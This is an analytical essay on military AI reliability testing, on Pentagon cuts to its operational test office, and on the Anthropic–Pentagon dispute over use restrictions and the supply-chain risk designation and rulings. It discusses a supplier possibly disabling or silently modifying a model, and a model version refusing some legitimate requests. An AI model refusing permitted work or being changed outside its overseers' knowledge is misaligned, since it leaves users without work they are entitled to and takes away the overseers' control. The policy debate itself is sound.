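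There is a serious case for fielding systems quickly, because people can also die when a good system is delayed, though these victims are harder to identify. F-16 pilots waited 30 years for a system to prevent crashes into the ground, and some of those who crashed that way would probably have lived if it had come sooner. Distrust and lack of money were largely to blame, but excessive testing would have had the same effect. In terms of the reliance threshold, a commander who holds back a good system incurs D, the loss from ignoring correct advice, every day.

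Hegseth made a version of this argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A rival that fields systems sooner also learns from them sooner. Real use can also produce trials far faster than a test range can. For example, a thousand operators using a system three times a day would produce 30,000 trials in ten days.

But those uses test a system only if somebody records whether each output was right. That is an excellent way to learn when a mistake means a badly drafted memo, but when it means a strike on the wrong building, the test subjects are the people being bombed. The follow-up that would reveal the mistake may also never happen, as after the Minab strike. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail about 30 times in those ten days.

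The strategy's measures of success are also a worry. Hegseth wants the department to track adoption rates and deployment speed, and to base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Measuring the effect on missions is reasonable, but heavy use shows only that people are willing to depend on a system, and they may be trusting it too much.

### Fewer people to run the tests

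The office that independently judges whether American weapons work is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes what the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found a year later:

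| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126 authorised | 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes on the office's oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

The number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four, even though the list of programmes had become much shorter. Staff told the auditors that they were overseeing weapons outside their fields and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That gap matters especially for AI, because jamming is one of the first things an enemy will try against a drone. The reorganisation also closed the directorate for emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office.

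Many new weapons now reach troops through a faster purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts using this route, and its staff feared that the armed services would use it to avoid legally required tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee these efforts.

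The cuts may have done less damage than these figures suggest. Some programmes left the list because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them, and the auditors identified a risk but no faulty weapon that had got through. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, though, because an office with fewer testers will document fewer shortfalls. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' phrase "undocumented shortfalls".

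The Pentagon's office for responsible AI was also short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that a second GAO audit found the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said this was because its organisers had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

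### Allowing a weapon in some places and not others

Testers can usually approve a weapon for some uses without approving it for all. In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood argues that asking whether a weapon is reliable makes little sense without specifying the task, the place and the user. A rifle that works in a temperate forest may jam in a sandy desert, and a marine who knows to keep the sand out will get better results than a novice.

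Wood's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source it can find. It does this very predictably, but it can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. Somebody who fires it where both are present is using a reliable weapon negligently. In contrast, Wood thinks it might be permissible to send an autonomous weapon to clear an enemy trench, within a fixed area and for a short time, because everything there is a military target. (Soldiers trying to surrender would complicate this, since the law protects them.)

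This is a good argument against a blanket ban based on reliability alone, but it also counts against blanket approval. It also means that proof requires more trials. If testers divide 30,000 failure-free trials equally among ten environments, the 3,000 trials in each can show only that the failure rate there is below about 1 in 1,000. Dividing the trials again between experts and novices weakens the result further.

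A commander can limit the weapon to settings where the evidence is strong. Suppose it has completed 3,000 trials without a failure against ships in open water, but only 50 in towns. The upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1% at sea and 6% in towns, so a commander might reasonably allow it at sea and forbid it in towns. These limits work only if people keep to them under pressure and notice when conditions change. Wood observes that a sandstorm can make a reliable system unreliable within an hour.

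### Why Anthropic refused and the Pentagon would not accept it

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about who gets to set such limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the appeals court's opinion, describes how it began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth's January strategy required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused two days later.

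Amodei gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. He said that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, although such weapons might one day be important for defence. He objected to mass surveillance on civil liberties grounds, and no test result would resolve that objection. His judgement about reliability was reasonable on the public evidence, since nobody is known to have shown that a language model can choose targets with anything close to the reliability that 30,000 trials without a failure would establish.

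The government argued that a supplier should not decide, because elected leaders and the commanders under them answer for the use of force and a company's executives do not. This argument did not depend on claiming that Claude was ready. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, presents the June memorandum as a continuation of this view, placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A commander also needs to know before an operation starts that the software will keep working.

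Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum set out most of the Pentagon's reasons, thought Anthropic had already given cause for doubt because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its own technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

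On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By then the military was using Claude in the war with Iran. An army may have to keep using a product it considers a risk until it has a replacement, but the use of Claude in combat suggests that the Pentagon was more worried about future access to Claude than about the quality of its answers.

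### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the cases went to different courts. Bot Mutiny reports that on 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the law that defines such risk more narrowly.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They agreed that the company's advocacy of AI safety is legally protected, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. They had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions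 under the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law mentions manipulation alongside sabotage and maliciously introduced functions, she read it as covering only deliberate subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

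Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says it never got the advance notice Congress required. The majority had considered any such error harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change the secretary's mind.

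The ruling still stood in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The prediction deserves only moderate confidence, because it rests on just three cases, chosen because they ended in reversal.

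### Is a supplier's power over its model a security risk?

Anthropic told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in Claude. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that needs new versions therefore depends on the company that trains them.

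The statistics of testing provide the strongest support for this argument. Thirty thousand trials without a failure are evidence only about the version tested. If a supplier can change that version without telling anyone, the military no longer knows what it is using, whatever the supplier's motives. A small change could also be hard to detect. If a new version refused one in 10,000 legitimate military requests, testers would need to try about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

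The June memorandum offers a direct remedy by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That seems right for any supplier, and the government could also test each version before accepting it. But this conflicts with the wish to install new models within 30 days of release, because faster adoption leaves the military less able to know what their makers have changed.

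Every company that trains new versions of its own model has this power, so it alone does not explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Anthropic had also openly refused certain uses, which the Pentagon could reasonably take as evidence that the company might one day use its power against the military's wishes. Yet a restriction written into a contract is the easiest kind to plan around. A supplier that had private reservations, or that had signed the "any lawful use" term without meaning it, would be harder to guard against. Excluding companies that state their limits gives other companies a reason not to disclose theirs.

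The majority considered a narrower response but accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. Such a review would certainly have been slow, but it is less clear that the Pentagon had to remove Claude from tasks that neither side objected to.

### Who should judge that a system is ready?

The judges in these cases had to decide what the law allowed the Pentagon to do with a supplier. None of their rulings settled whether Claude, or any similar model, is reliable enough to select targets.

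Anthropic knows more than the military about how its models fail, including in tests it has not published. The military knows more about the mission, the enemy and how often people make mistakes at the task the model would do, and it has to weigh the harm of acting against the harm of holding back. Both also have interests that could distort their judgement. A company may refuse a use to protect its reputation, and a department that has promised to move fast may be reluctant to accept that a system isn't ready.

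Allowing "any lawful use" doesn't fully settle whether a model is reliable enough for a particular use. The law requires some reliability, since states must test new weapons and may not use ones that they can't direct at a military target. But a use can be lawful in principle and still be a bad idea with a model that makes too many mistakes. The Pentagon could argue that a supplier's veto is unnecessary because Directive 3000.09 already requires testing and senior approval, but the department has weakened that argument by cutting its testing staff, listing testing among its blockers and putting the directive under revision.

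Anthropic's prohibition has a weakness too, because it applied regardless of how dangerous a mistake would be in a given setting. Wood's argument suggests that a model might be acceptable for intercepting drones over open sea long before anyone should let it choose targets in a town. A contract could lift the prohibition one setting at a time, once an independent tester had shown that the model met a failure rate both sides had agreed in advance, and require new tests after each update. The Pentagon's operational test office would be the obvious body to run the tests, but it would need more than 45 civilian staff.
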